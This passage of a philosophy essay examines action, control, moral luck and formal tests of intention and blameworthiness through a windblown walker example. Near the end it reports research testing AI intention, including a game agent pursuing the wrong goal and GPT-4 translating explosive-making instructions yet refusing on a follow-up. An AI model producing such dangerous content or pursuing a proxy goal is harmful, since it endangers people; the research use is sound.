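| Controlled it | Only by staying off the ledge | No | No | No |
| Answerable for it | Debatable | No | For deciding to jump | For deciding to jump, perhaps also for the fall |

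Causation is the easiest of the five to establish and the least informative. Rosa would not have fallen if she had gone inland, but Peter would not have fallen if he had stayed at home. The difference is that Rosa's decision raised her risk of a fall and Peter's lowered his. The wind also caused both falls, and nobody blames it. Martin and Cushman (2016) discuss why people forgive what an agent could not control. One explanation is that the agent did not cause the harm, but they note that this is less appealing at first sight because we routinely treat inanimate things as causes.

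Julia and Ned both decided to go into the water, and both went in, but neither jumped. Julia's decision made no difference, because the gust would have thrown her in anyway. Ned's decision did cause him to end up where he had decided to go, so a decision can cause the intended result without the agent having done what he decided.

### Actions as bodily movements

In a 1971 essay, the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that an event is someone's action if she did it intentionally under at least one description. A fall is not an action in this sense, though it is an act in the broad sense of anything the body does. Suppose a man deliberately empties a cup of coffee, thinking that it holds tea. He didn't spill coffee intentionally, but he did intentionally spill what was in the cup, and this was the same event, so it was his action. If somebody jogs his hand and the coffee spills, he didn't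 spill it intentionally under any description, so he has not acted. Julia is in the same position as the man whose hand is jogged.

Davidson also held that all our basic actions are movements of our bodies. A queen who pours poison into the king's ear kills him, but she has nothing more to do once she has moved her hand. "She killed the king" describes that movement by its result. McGinn, in *Action and Trying*, quotes Davidson's summary: "We never do more than move our bodies; the rest is up to nature".

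On Davidson's view, Rosa's last action is her last step on the rock. We can describe that step by what followed, for instance as the step that took her into the wind. If a member of the lifeboat crew is hurt, we can even describe it as the step that led to his injury. The view therefore explains how Rosa can have done something that ended in a fall, but it doesn't follow that she chose to fall.

A passage on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2011) rejects this division between the body and nature. It holds that walking, running and skiing are not bodily movements plus the events they cause. A person can walk only on a surface, in a world that also acts on her. This is a fair description of walking, and it makes it harder to say where Rosa's action ends. A steady wind that she leans into is part of how she walks, but the gust that throws her is not, although both are air pushing on her body.

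### The climber's loosened grip

According to Davidson, Rosa's step is an action because it was caused by her desire to reach the hut and her belief that stepping forward would help. *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* explains that many later theorists appeal instead to a single state of intention or planning, and hold that someone does a thing intentionally only if she intended to do it.

Ned's case is a problem for both versions, because he had the desire, the belief and the intention, and they caused him to go over the edge. Davidson raised this difficulty himself in 1973. In his example, a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His reasons for letting go caused his hand to open, but he did not let go intentionally, and he may never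 have chosen to.

Philosophers call this a wayward, or deviant, causal chain. The chain can also go astray after the movement. In another example that Davidson discussed, a man shoots at his victim and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The gunman fired intentionally and wanted the victim dead, but the death did not happen the way he had planned. We can deal with this case by requiring that events roughly follow the agent's plan. That requirement helps less with the climber, since people rarely have a plan for how their decisions will move their muscles.

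Some causal theorists therefore require the intention to cause the movement directly. Ned's fright came between his decision and his fall, but nerve signals come between decision and movement in every action, so these theorists must explain why fright is the wrong kind of link. Others require the movement to follow the details of the intention. If Ned had decided to jump from further to the left, a real jump would have started further to the left, whereas his shaking legs would have tipped him over where he stood. This test gives the right answer for Ned, but a patient might also pass it if a surgeon read her decisions and moved her legs to match by remote control, and it is doubtful whether she would then be walking. Davidson accepted that reasons must cause an action in the right way but despaired of spelling out what that way was.

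### Guidance

In *The Problem of Action* (1978), Harry Frankfurt set out to explain the contrast between "what an agent does" and "what merely happens to him" (quoted in Butterfill, *Mind and Reality Lecture 12*). He thought causal theories were wrong to draw this contrast by looking at what came before a movement, and he looked instead at the movement while it is going on. He held that a person is acting if her movements, as they occur, are under her guidance (Aguilar 2021).

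Guidance doesn't require constant effort. Frankfurt described a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver is happy with its speed and direction and never touches the controls. He is still guiding the car because he is ready to intervene if necessary and can do so more or less effectively. If he were asleep, he would not be guiding it, even if it followed the same course.

Frankfurt's account also covers creatures that may have no intentions. Butterfill explains the reasoning in the lecture *Frankfurt’s Argument from Spiders*. A spider that walks across its web is acting, but if someone else moves the spider across the web, the movement only happens to it. Frankfurt took this to be the same contrast that we find in human beings, so the contrast can't depend on higher faculties that spiders lack. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, also warns that philosophers who start from human intentional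 action struggle to give a positive account of simpler forms of agency. Davidson's defenders could answer that spiders do have intentions of a modest sort, a possibility Butterfill also raises.

The account easily explains the four falls. Rosa and Peter guide their steps only until the gust arrives. Julia has not begun to jump when the wind takes her, so there is no jump for her to guide. Once Ned's legs start to shake, he can't correct what they do, so his fall is not his action even though his decision caused it. We can reach this verdict without specifying the right kind of causal chain.

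Some movements are harder to classify. If Rosa's arms fly out and catch at the rock, the reflex serves a purpose, but it may be over before she could alter it. Frankfurt similarly held that the widening of the pupils in dim light has a purpose but is guided by a mechanism in the body, not by the person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several levels of action and puts involuntary behaviour below the goal-directed activity of Frankfurt's spider. If Rosa staggers for three steps while trying to keep her balance, she is guiding her legs to some extent, so it seems best to say that guidance comes in degrees.

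Causal theorists can reply by asking what readiness to intervene consists of. If it consists of intentions that would cause corrections when needed, then guidance is itself a causal notion, and those intentions could cause a correction in the wrong way, as happened with the climber's grip. Guidance also applies most directly to movements. Rosa guided every step onto the ledge, but that doesn't settle how she is related to the fall that followed.

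### Trying without moving

McGinn thinks Davidson's summary overstates what we do. He imagines someone with paralysis whose physiotherapist asks her to move her arm. She tries, but her arm doesn't move. Her body is part of nature too, and it can resist her as a heavy weight can. McGinn asks whether it is more accurate to say that we never do more than try.

In 1890, William James described a patient who had lost all feeling in his arm. If he was asked to raise it while his eyes were closed and someone held it still, he was astonished to find, on opening his eyes, that it had not moved. Many philosophers conclude that he had tried to raise it. Some also argue that successful actions involve trying, since the patient noticed no difference between failing and succeeding until he looked.

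Brian O'Shaughnessy gave an argument for the more general claim. Suppose an onlooker has reason to think a man's arm may be paralysed, and remarks that the man is at least trying to lift it. If the arm then goes up normally, the remark was still true. So the man was trying, even though he had no difficulty and it would have been odd to mention it.

James's patient shows that a person without feeling in a limb can mistake a failed attempt for a successful one. The case is weaker evidence that every action begins with a separate inner event of trying. When the arm does go up, trying to raise it may just be raising it, as described by someone who doubts the result. Outside forces can also prevent an agent from trying. Julia had decided to jump, but the wind threw her in before she could try, and earlier cases showed that something can prevent a decision too.

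### Choosing a gamble and choosing its result

On Jeffrey's view of options, Rosa chose a 99% chance of crossing and a 1% chance of falling. This may seem to imply that when the gust came, she got something she had chosen.

There is a reasonable case for this. Rosa knew that she might fall, and she could have ruled it out by going inland. She also weighed that risk and took it because the ledge was still worth more to her than the path. Similarly, we would have little sympathy for a gambler who lost a fair bet and then complained that he hadn't chosen to lose.

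The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew a related distinction in 1981. *Option luck* is how a deliberate gamble turns out, when the person should have anticipated the risk and could have declined it. *Brute luck* is how other risks turn out. Rosa has bad option luck and Peter has bad brute luck. Dworkin used the distinction to argue that society has more reason to compensate people like Peter. But even if Rosa should bear the loss from her gamble, it doesn't follow that she chose to lose.

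The stronger claim, that choosing a gamble is choosing its result, has an odd consequence. Suppose Rosa's sister, who has the same beliefs and desires, makes the same decision a day earlier and crosses in calm air. On the stronger claim, Rosa would have chosen to fall and her sister to arrive safely. Their choices would differ because of a wind that blew after both had chosen. Rosa also did not want to fall, and falling did not help her reach the hut.

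The claim also implies too much. No route is entirely safe, and Peter presumably knew that freak gusts occur inland. If accepting a risk were enough for choosing the outcome, he would have chosen his fall too, and everyone who bought a lottery ticket would have chosen whether to win. A defender could reply that only substantial risks count, but the size of the risk seems to matter because it affects how far the choice settles the result. A patient who agrees to an operation that is certain to leave a scar has chosen to have the scar, though she doesn't aim at it. Someone who walks out onto the ledge in a gale, with a 99% chance of falling, comes close to choosing the fall in the same way. When the chance was 1%, Rosa's decision settled only the odds. She chose to run the risk, and people can ask her to justify that.

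### The control principle and moral luck

People may ask Rosa to justify something that affects others, since her fall brings out the lifeboat. Suppose a crew member breaks his leg during the rescue, while nobody has to go out for her sister. Is Rosa more to blame than her sister?

According to the *control principle*, it is appropriate to judge a person morally only to the extent that what we judge her for depends on factors under her control. *Looking for Control* connects the principle with Kant, who held that the will is the proper object of moral assessment. Rosa and her sister willed the same thing, and neither controlled the wind, so the principle implies that they are equally to blame. Yet many people would feel that Rosa has something on her conscience that her sister does not.

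The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) uses the term *moral luck* for cases in which we can correctly judge an agent even though a significant aspect of what we judge her for is beyond her control. Bernard Williams, who introduced the term, expected it to sound like an oxymoron. He and Thomas Nagel made the problem famous with two papers in 1976, though *The Problem of Moral Luck* traces the underlying difficulty to Joel Feinberg in 1962.

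Williams's main example is a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who abandons his family to pursue his art. Williams suggests that only success could justify this choice, and the painter can't know in advance that he will succeed. This conflicts with decision theory, according to which his later masterpieces can't improve the decision he made when he left. Williams also describes a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel a kind of regret that a bystander will not, and we would think less of him if he shrugged it off. Peter may feel the same regret about the injured crew member, even if no one thinks he did anything wrong.

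Nagel defined luck as a lack of control and found it almost everywhere. *Responsibility and Moral Luck*, in Introduction to Ethics, lists several of his types. Rosa's gust is *resultant* luck, because it affects how her act turns out. Her coming to a fork with a ledge is *circumstantial* luck. Her boldness, if she was born with it, is *constitutive* luck, and the earlier events that led to her decision are *causal* luck. If we discount everything she didn't control, what is left to judge shrinks towards what Nagel called "an extensionless point".

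He thought the problem involved more than calling uncontrolled things bad. A course handout, *Moral luck* (2017), contrasts "it is bad that Lenin exists" with "Lenin is bad". Only the second is a judgment of a person. Similarly, everyone can agree that Rosa's fall was worse than her sister's safe crossing without agreeing that Rosa is worse than her sister.

Michael Zimmerman replies to Nagel by distinguishing what people are to blame for from how blameworthy they are. In his example, George shoots and kills Henry. Georg shoots at Henrik in just the same way, but a passing bird intercepts the bullet. George is to blame for more things than Georg, because he is to blame for a death, but they are equally blameworthy. Similarly, Rosa may be to blame for an injury and her sister only for the risk, without Rosa being any more blameworthy.

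This seems right about the two sisters, and it explains why people want to say different things about them. It is harder to accept when Zimmerman extends it to circumstantial luck. Suppose a third sister would have taken the ledge if a closed road had not kept her at home. By the same reasoning, she is as blameworthy as Rosa, though she has done nothing anyone could blame her for. Zimmerman accepts this conclusion. Beach (2012), in *Moral Luck*, avoids it by requiring less control. He argues that an agent has enough control for responsibility if she controls which of her live options she takes, even if she had no say in what those options were. On this view, the third sister never made the choice for which we would blame her.

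Others reject the control principle as it applies to results. Hartman argues in *In Defense of Moral Luck* that certain kinds of luck in results, circumstances and character can partly determine how blameworthy someone is. His view fits the feeling that Rosa did something worse. But it requires Rosa to be more blameworthy than her sister even though they deliberated, decided and moved in the same way until the gust.

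### When the result was coming anyway

The control principle might suggest that a person can't be responsible for something she was unable to avoid. In 1969, Frankfurt argued against a version of this, the *principle of alternate possibilities*, which holds that a person is morally responsible for what he has done only if he could have done otherwise. Suppose that Black wants Jones to perform a certain act and can control what Jones decides, but will step in only if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides to perform the act for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems fully responsible, since Black played no part in what happened.

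Like Schwarz's demon at the junction, Black in Frankfurt's example stands by without intervening, and critics have asked how he knows when to act. If an earlier sign guarantees Jones's decision, then something had already determined it, and people who think determinism excludes responsibility will deny that Jones is responsible. If the sign doesn't guarantee the decision, Jones could still decide otherwise after Black has chosen not to intervene. Frankfurt's supporters have tried to design cases without such a sign, and the dispute continues.

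Di Nucci raises a different objection, that Frankfurt's 1969 argument conflicts with Frankfurt's 1978 account of action. If Black took over, Jones would no longer guide the movements of his body, so they would not be his action. Jones could therefore have avoided performing the action, though not the movement. This objection is strong if Black would move Jones's limbs, but weaker if Black would only change Jones's decision and leave him to carry it out, because Jones would then guide the movement in at least the sense in which a spider guides its own movements.

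John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza considered unavoidable results as well as unavoidable acts. In one of their cases, a soldier called Betty sets off explosives in a glacier and starts an avalanche that crushes an enemy fortress. Unknown to her, the ice is eroding, and a natural avalanche would have crushed the fortress at the same time if she had not set off the explosives. Betty could not have prevented the destruction, but she seems responsible for it because her action caused it.

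In Fischer and Ravizza's explanation, the agent's movement must come from a process in her that responds to reasons, and the result must depend on that movement. To test the second condition, we keep the process that actually led to the result and ignore triggers that would have operated only if she had acted differently. If we ignore the erosion, there would have been no avalanche without Betty's charge, so she meets this condition.

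This approach explains why Julia's excuse depends on whether she jumped or the wind threw her in. In the original case, she can excuse herself to the lifeboat crew by pointing to the wind. Suppose instead that she had jumped one second before the gust. She would have made the same decision, and she would still have ended up in the water whatever she did, but she could not excuse herself by saying that the wind was about to throw her in.

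The test is less helpful for distinguishing Rosa from Peter, because each could have avoided the actual gust by taking the other route. To explain why only Rosa has anything to answer for, we have to add that she could foresee the danger and he could not, which Fischer and Ravizza treat as a separate condition on responsibility.

### Judging decisions by their results

Psychologists have tested whether people judge decisions by results that the decision-maker did not control. In the best-known experiments, reported in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), participants read about a 55-year-old man with a painful heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. The operation succeeds in one version and kills the patient in another.

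Twenty students rated 15 medical decisions of this kind on a scale from -3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The physician's decision to perform the bypass averaged 0.85 when the operation succeeded and -0.05 when the patient died. Across all the matched pairs, good results raised the ratings by an average of 0.70 points. Students rated the successful version higher in 44% of pairs, the failed version higher in 9%, and both the same in the rest. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they ought to take results into account. Seven said no, although those seven had rated the successes higher.

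A bad result can be a fair reason to suspect that a decision-maker knew of dangers that we did not. To rule this out, Baron and Hershey ran another experiment with simple gambles, and told 40 participants that a fair roulette wheel determined the results and that there was nothing more to know. In one case, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, and participants rated his decision on a scale from -30 to 30. The average rating was 7.5 when he gambled and won, and -6.5 when he gambled and lost. When he took the $200, the ratings still depended on how the gamble would have turned out, averaging 15.1 if he would have lost and 9.3 if he would have won. People could likewise judge Rosa more harshly for her decision on the day of the gust, although she took no greater risk that day.

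Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people online. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could adjust an answer to match an earlier one.

| Who decided | Rating after success | Rating after failure | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

The effect size is the difference between the two averages in standard deviations, and psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large. Unlike Baron and Hershey's eight students, most participants thought the outcome *should* count, and only 44 said it should not. Those 44 also showed the effect, with a size of 0.64. Some of the others may have thought the question was about possible outcomes, which are reasonable to consider. Participants also held decision-makers slightly more responsible for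 the decision after a success (6.01 out of 7) than after a failure (5.51), so they were not treating responsibility simply as blame.

Not every study has found that results affect judgements. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* reports an attempt to repeat a finding that chance results change how ethical a decision seems. The main preregistered analysis did not confirm that finding.

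*No luck for moral luck* (Kneer and Machery, 2019) measured blame directly, rather than ratings of a decision's quality. In its scenario, Anna and Beth each leave a two-year-old son beside a filled bath for five minutes to answer the telephone. Beth's son is still standing there when she returns, but Anna's son has drowned. The 196 participants each read about one of the mothers, and those who read about Anna gave harsher ratings. The effect was 0.44 for wrongness, 0.39 for blame and 0.79 for deserved punishment.

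A separate group of 95 people read about both mothers and rated them side by side. Kneer and Machery later repeated this with 320 people and a story about two toymakers who use untested paint, which turns out to contain lead in only one case. The shares who gave the lucky and unlucky agents identical ratings were:

| | Wrongness | Blame | Permissibility | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bath | 89% | 87% | 96% | 64% |
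| Toymaker | 89% | 83% | 90% | 55% |

Kneer and Machery conclude that the philosophical puzzle of resultant moral luck does not arise, because on reflection most people don't believe that luck affects blame. The figures undermine the claim that everyone finds Rosa more blameworthy than her sister, but they are weaker evidence that there is no puzzle. People who rate two cases side by side may give matching answers to look consistent. Whom they resent and what they feel guilty about may also commit them in practice to a different view from the one they state on reflection.

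The results help explain why people who see only one case are harsher on the unlucky agent. In a further experiment with 566 participants, those who read that the child had drowned put the probability of an accident at 59%, compared with 47% among those who read that he was safe. They also agreed more strongly that the mother should have known an accident was likely, though they did not think she had actually known more. The drowning made the danger seem greater in hindsight, so the mother seemed more negligent. Nobes (2023) observes that most researchers in this area had varied only intentions and outcomes, and few had considered negligence.

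Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, followed this up in ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 participants. In one story, a farmer houses fruit pickers near a river that flooded two years ago. She spends this year's flood-protection money on their kitchens. When separate groups judged the version with a fatal flood and the version without one, the outcome's effect was 0.70 on blame and 1.18 on punishment. When the same people judged both versions, it fell to 0.49 and 0.63. Kneer and Skoczeń infer that people who judge one case alone are partly making a mistake by their own standards.

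They also tested ways to correct the mistake. Asking people to estimate the risk before they learned the result helped only somewhat, as did asking them to imagine a different result. Having an expert state what the probability had been beforehand worked best. A forecaster who confirmed that the risk on the ledge was 1% might therefore protect Rosa from some unfair blame. But Baron and Hershey's roulette cases already stated the odds, and people still rated the gambles as worse decisions when they lost. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch, in *Looking back on the London Olympics*, likewise report that outcomes and hindsight independently affect how people evaluate decisions.

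Punishment remains the exception: many people want to punish the unlucky agent more even when they see both cases together. David Lewis offered a possible justification in 1989, while discussing why the law punishes murder more severely than attempted murder. If a court openly sentenced everyone who attempted murder to a lottery, with a severe punishment for those who drew the short straw, all of them would face the same risk for the same wrong. Lewis pointed out that existing law does nearly this, using the victim's survival as the lottery. Two people who make equally dangerous attempts accept the same gamble on their punishment, just as Rosa and her sister accepted the same gamble on the wind. Lewis left open whether such a lottery is just.

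## Formal tests of what an agent brought about

Words such as "intended" and "controlled" are loose in ordinary use, but logicians and computer scientists have given some of them exact definitions. To compare their verdicts, we can apply them all to the simplest version of the ledge, with two choices and two states of the wind:

| | Calm | Gust |
|---|---|---|
| Ledge | arrives by the ledge | falls |
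| Path | arrives by the path | arrives by the path |

Assume for now that the wind is still open when she chooses and that her choice doesn't affect it.

### Seeing to it that

*Stit* logic takes its name from the phrase "sees to it that". *Agency and obligation* (Horty 1996) credits its treatment of action to the philosophers Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Action* (2009) describes stit's model of time as a tree, with one past and many possible futures. A complete branch is a *history*. An agent usually can't pick out a single history, but her choice rules some out, so each choice corresponds to the set of histories that remain possible if she makes it. The walker has four histories, one for each cell of the table, and each of her choices leaves two open.

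The definition has two versions. In the simpler one, an agent sees to it that something is true if it is true in every history her choice leaves open. This awkwardly implies that everyone sees to it that 2 + 2 = 4. The *deliberative* version, the subject of Belnap and Horty's *The deliberative stit* (1995), adds that the thing must be false in some history that was open when she chose, so the matter must not have been settled already.

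On the deliberative version, a walker who takes the path sees to it that she does not fall, because she is safe in both of her remaining histories and could have fallen if she had taken the ledge. If she takes the ledge and arrives safely, she does not see to it that she doesn't fall, because her choice left a fall possible. If she takes the ledge and falls, she does not see to it that she falls, because her choice also left a safe crossing possible.

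But by taking the ledge, she does see to it that she falls if there is a gust. The statement "if there is a gust, she falls" is true in both histories on the ledge. In one there is a gust and she falls, and in the other there is no gust, in which case logicians count the statement as true. The statement is false on the path in a gust. In this precise sense, she chose to risk the fall but did not choose the fall itself.

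These verdicts change if the weather was inevitable before she chose, even if she had no way of knowing what it would be. If a gust was certain to come, she would fall on the ledge but not on the path, so by taking the ledge she sees to it that she falls. If calm was certain, nobody sees to it that she is safe, even if she takes the path.

Some logicians therefore add a condition about what the agent knows. *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic* (2022) describes a proposal by Horty and Pacuit for an operator that applies only when the agent does a type of action that she knows will guarantee the result. In this sense, a walker who doesn't know about the gust does not see to it that she falls.

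Stit can also represent the wind as a second agent. According to *Action, Failure and Free Will Choice in Stit Logic* (Broersen and Meyer, 2014), the theory's central axiom is that agents who choose at the same moment can't impair one another's capacity to choose. The wind can therefore spoil the crossing but can't stop the walker from choosing the ledge. Broersen and Meyer distinguish this freedom of choice from freedom of will and freedom of action.

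Horty used stit to define what an agent ought to do, by ranking choices by dominance. One choice dominates another if it is at least as good in every state and better in some. Dominance ranks neither of the walker's choices above the other, however unlikely a gust is, because the ledge is better in calm air and the path is better in a gust. *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (2025) adds time to the study of obligation in stit.

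### What the walker can ensure

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant's theory of Cartesian frames starts from the same idea of a guarantee but concerns what an agent *could* bring about. *Cartesian Frames* (2020) defines a frame as a set A of ways the agent can be, a set E of ways the environment can be, and a function that assigns a possible world, written a · e, to each pair (a, e). The walker's table is a frame, with her choices as rows and the wind as columns. We can treat its four cells as four different worlds, since the weather differs even where the outcome is the same.

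A property, such as "she does not fall", is the set S of worlds in which it holds. Garrabrant defines three terms:

- S is **ensurable** if some row lies entirely inside S: there is an a such that, for every e, a · e is in S.
- S is **preventable** if some row lies entirely outside S.
- S is **controllable** if it is both ensurable and preventable.

For the walker, this gives:

| Property | Ensurable | Preventable | Controllable |
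|---|---|---|---|
| She takes the ledge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She does not fall | Yes, by the path | No | No |
| She falls | No | Yes, by the path | No |
| If there is a gust, she falls | Yes, by the ledge | No | No |
| There is a gust | No | No | No |

She can guarantee her safety but doesn't control it, because control in this sense also requires the power to guarantee the opposite, and none of her choices guarantees a fall. If she had a third choice, to jump, she would control whether she falls. But if she took the ledge and a gust threw her off, the option to jump would not give her any more control over that fall. Garrabrant's terms describe her powers before she chooses, and those powers are the same whether she then arrives or falls.

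With a perfect forecast, she could adopt the policy of taking the ledge if it is calm and the path if there is a gust, or the reverse. She could then control whether she gets the best result the weather allows. She still couldn't guarantee a fall, because no policy makes her fall in calm air. She also couldn't control the gust. Garrabrant calls a property *observable* if, for any two of an agent's choices, she can follow one when the property holds and the other when it does not. He proves that an agent can never control what she can observe, provided the environment has at least one possible state.

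The entries in a frame can also be utilities. Another paper called *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) gives the example of a driver who can take a seaside road, worth 1 in rain, 5 under cloud and 7 in sun, or a highway worth 5 in any weather. She can ensure a utility of at least 5, or at least 6 if she discovers a country road that is always worth 6. The walker can ensure 8 by taking the path, while the ledge guarantees her only -90. If she judged her options only by what they guarantee, she would take the path even when the chance of a gust was one in a million. Training against an adversary can produce the same caution.

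### Moving the line between agent and environment

So far, we have treated whatever chooses between the ledge and the path as the agent, and the wind as outside it. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* treats this as one of many ways to separate an agent from its environment, given the same set of possible worlds. What happens if we count the walker's wind-blown body as part of the agent?

The rows would then have to include "her body crosses the ledge" and "her body falls off the ledge". But a frame needs a world for every combination of row and column, and in none of the four worlds does her body fall in calm air. The wind therefore has to be part of the agent too. This leaves an environment with one possible state and an agent with four rows, each containing a single world. The enlarged agent can ensure a fall or prevent one, and it controls every property that holds in some of the four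 worlds but not in others.

We can also move the line the other way. If a brain injury determines which route she takes, we might count her decision as part of the environment. The remaining agent has only one row, so it controls nothing.

The answer to "could she control whether she fell?" is therefore no in the original frame, yes in the enlarged one and no for the bystander. These answers need not be equally good. The enlarged agent "chooses" whether the wind blows, which is not something anyone deliberates about. By assumption, the agent in a frame can choose freely among its rows, so we need another basis for deciding what counts as part of the agent. Frankfurt's idea of guidance could supply one, since the walker guides her steps but not the gust.

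### Degrees of blameworthiness

Stit and Cartesian frames ignore how likely the gust is. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, make likelihood central. They compare the probability of a result under the agent's act a with its probability under an alternative a′:

δ = max(0, P(result if a) - P(result if a′))

If there is a 5% chance of a gust, the walker has a 5% chance of falling from the ledge and no chance of falling on the path, so δ is 0.05. If the path had a 1% risk of a fall, δ would be 0.04. δ is the same kind of difference as the factor 1 - a - b, which measured how much a decision changed the chance of an act.

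Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner then allow for cost. Suppose Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, and did nothing. His choice changed Tom's chance of dying by the largest possible amount, but few people would blame him. They therefore multiply δ by a factor that falls as the alternative becomes more costly than the act:

blameworthiness = δ × (N - max(c(a′) - c(a), 0)) / N

Here c is the expected cost of an act. Whoever makes the judgement chooses N, which must be larger than any of the costs. The larger N is, the less the cost matters. If the path is long and dull enough to cost the walker 2 points more than the ledge, and N is 10, her blameworthiness for a fall drops from 0.05 to 0.04. If she has several alternatives, her score is the highest she gets when her act is compared with each of them.

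The score of 0.05 measures how much she could have lowered the chance of a fall. It does not mean that 5% of the blame is hers and the rest is due to the wind. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner calculate the score from the probabilities before the act, so it is the same whether or not the gust comes. Rosa and her sister therefore get equal scores, as the control principle requires.

These probabilities need not be the agent's own. If a doctor doesn't read a warning about a drug and believes the drug is harmless, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use the probability of harm he would have assigned if he had read the warning. A walker who put the risk at 1% because she ignored a notice that listed it as 5% would score 0.05.

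The measure has a surprising consequence for Frankfurt's cases. Suppose it is certain that if Jones doesn't poison Smith, Black will persuade him to shoot Smith instead. Then Jones's blameworthiness for the death is 0, although he intends to kill Smith. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this, and add that such certainty is unrealistic. But if the probability that Black would succeed were 99.9%, the score would still be only 0.001, and it is hard to believe that Jones is almost blameless for killing Smith because Black was ready to persuade him to do it another way. A defender can point out that Jones usually doesn't know about Black, so a reasonable estimate of the probability that Black would succeed would be much lower.

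Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat causation as a separate part of responsibility, to be judged after the event. Under the definition they use, an act caused a result if a different act would have avoided it with certain other facts held fixed as they actually were. Suppose Suzy throws a rock and breaks a bottle, and Billy would have thrown his if she hadn't. Suzy still caused the bottle to break, because we can hold fixed the fact that Billy did not throw.

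### Was the fall intended?

The same paper defines intended acts and intended results. An agent intended an act if she had at least one alternative and expected the act to be at least as good as any other. At a 5% risk, the path is the better route, so a walker who took the ledge wouldn't count as having intended to take it. That verdict is plausible if she wandered onto the ledge by mistake, but not if she took it on a dare, against her better judgement. To test whether she intended the *fall*, we need a risk small enough to give her good reason to take the ledge. At 1%, the ledge is worth 9.

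Under the test for results, an agent intends to affect a result if she would have had no reason for her act had the result not depended on it. Suppose the path would somehow have ended the same way as the ledge, whatever way that was. The path would then be worth 9 too, and she would have no reason to prefer the ledge. So by taking the ledge she intends to affect how her walk ends. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count the best ending she thinks the ledge might have as the one she intends, so she intends to arrive by the ledge and does not intend to fall.

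*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) develops a related definition of intention for artificial agents. Roughly, an agent intends to cause a result with an act if another act would be just as good, provided that the same result was guaranteed. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would no longer want to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He would still want to start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

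The full definition fixes results separately in each state of the world and looks for the smallest set of them that would make another act as good. For the walker at 1%, the sums are:

- **Fix only the calm result:** the path would give her the ledge's 10 in calm air and its own 8 in a gust, so it would be worth 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 8 = 9.98.
- **Fix only the gust result:** the path would give her its own 8 in calm air and a fall in a gust, so it would be worth 0.99 × 8 + 0.01 × (-90) = 7.02.

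The ledge is worth 9. Fixing the calm result is enough to make the path at least as good as the ledge, but fixing the fall makes the path worse. The walker therefore intends to arrive by the ledge in calm air and does not intend to fall in a gust.

Working state by state also corrects a fault in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition. Ward and colleagues imagine an algorithm that shows someone addictive videos to keep them watching. The algorithm earns the most when the user falls asleep with the app on, which sometimes happens but which the algorithm can't affect. Because Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner pick the best possible result, their definition implies that the algorithm intends the user to watch only when the user is asleep. Ward and colleagues prove that on their own definition, an agent's decision must be a cause of whatever she intentionally brings about, at least according to her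 model of the world.

They also propose a version that doesn't require knowing an agent's beliefs. If the agent changes its behaviour once a result is guaranteed, it intended that result. Other researchers had trained a program to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin in front of the program, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin did not fully explain its behaviour. A program trained with coins in many places did change its route.

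Ward and colleagues tried the same test on the language model GPT-4. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on the way, it recommended the aspirin. By this test, the model had intended to get the user an ambulance. In another case, it translated instructions for making an explosive but refused when the user claimed to already know how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that the model had intended to teach the user how to make explosives. More likely, the extra remark made the request look dangerous. A change in behaviour is therefore good evidence of intention only if the change in the situation does nothing except guarantee the result.

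Neither definition distinguishes well between intending and hoping. Someone who buys a lottery ticket in order to win would count as intending to win, though Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that "hopes" would be the better word. The walker's safe arrival was 99% likely, so it is more natural to say she intended it.

### Between a guarantee and a raised risk

The tests disagree about what actually happened as well as about what the walker wanted. With a 5% chance of a gust, they give these results:

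| | Ledge, calm | Ledge, gust | Path, calm | Path, gust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | safe | falls | safe | safe |
| Does she see to it? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does her choice cause it? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Blameworthiness for a fall, before cost | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

Under stit, a walker on the path gets credit for her safety even on a calm day, when she would have been just as safe on the ledge. Under the causal test, she gets credit only when there is a gust. The tests differ because the causal test holds the actual weather fixed, while stit covers all the weather that was possible when she chose. If the weather was settled before she chose, the two tests agree in all four cases.

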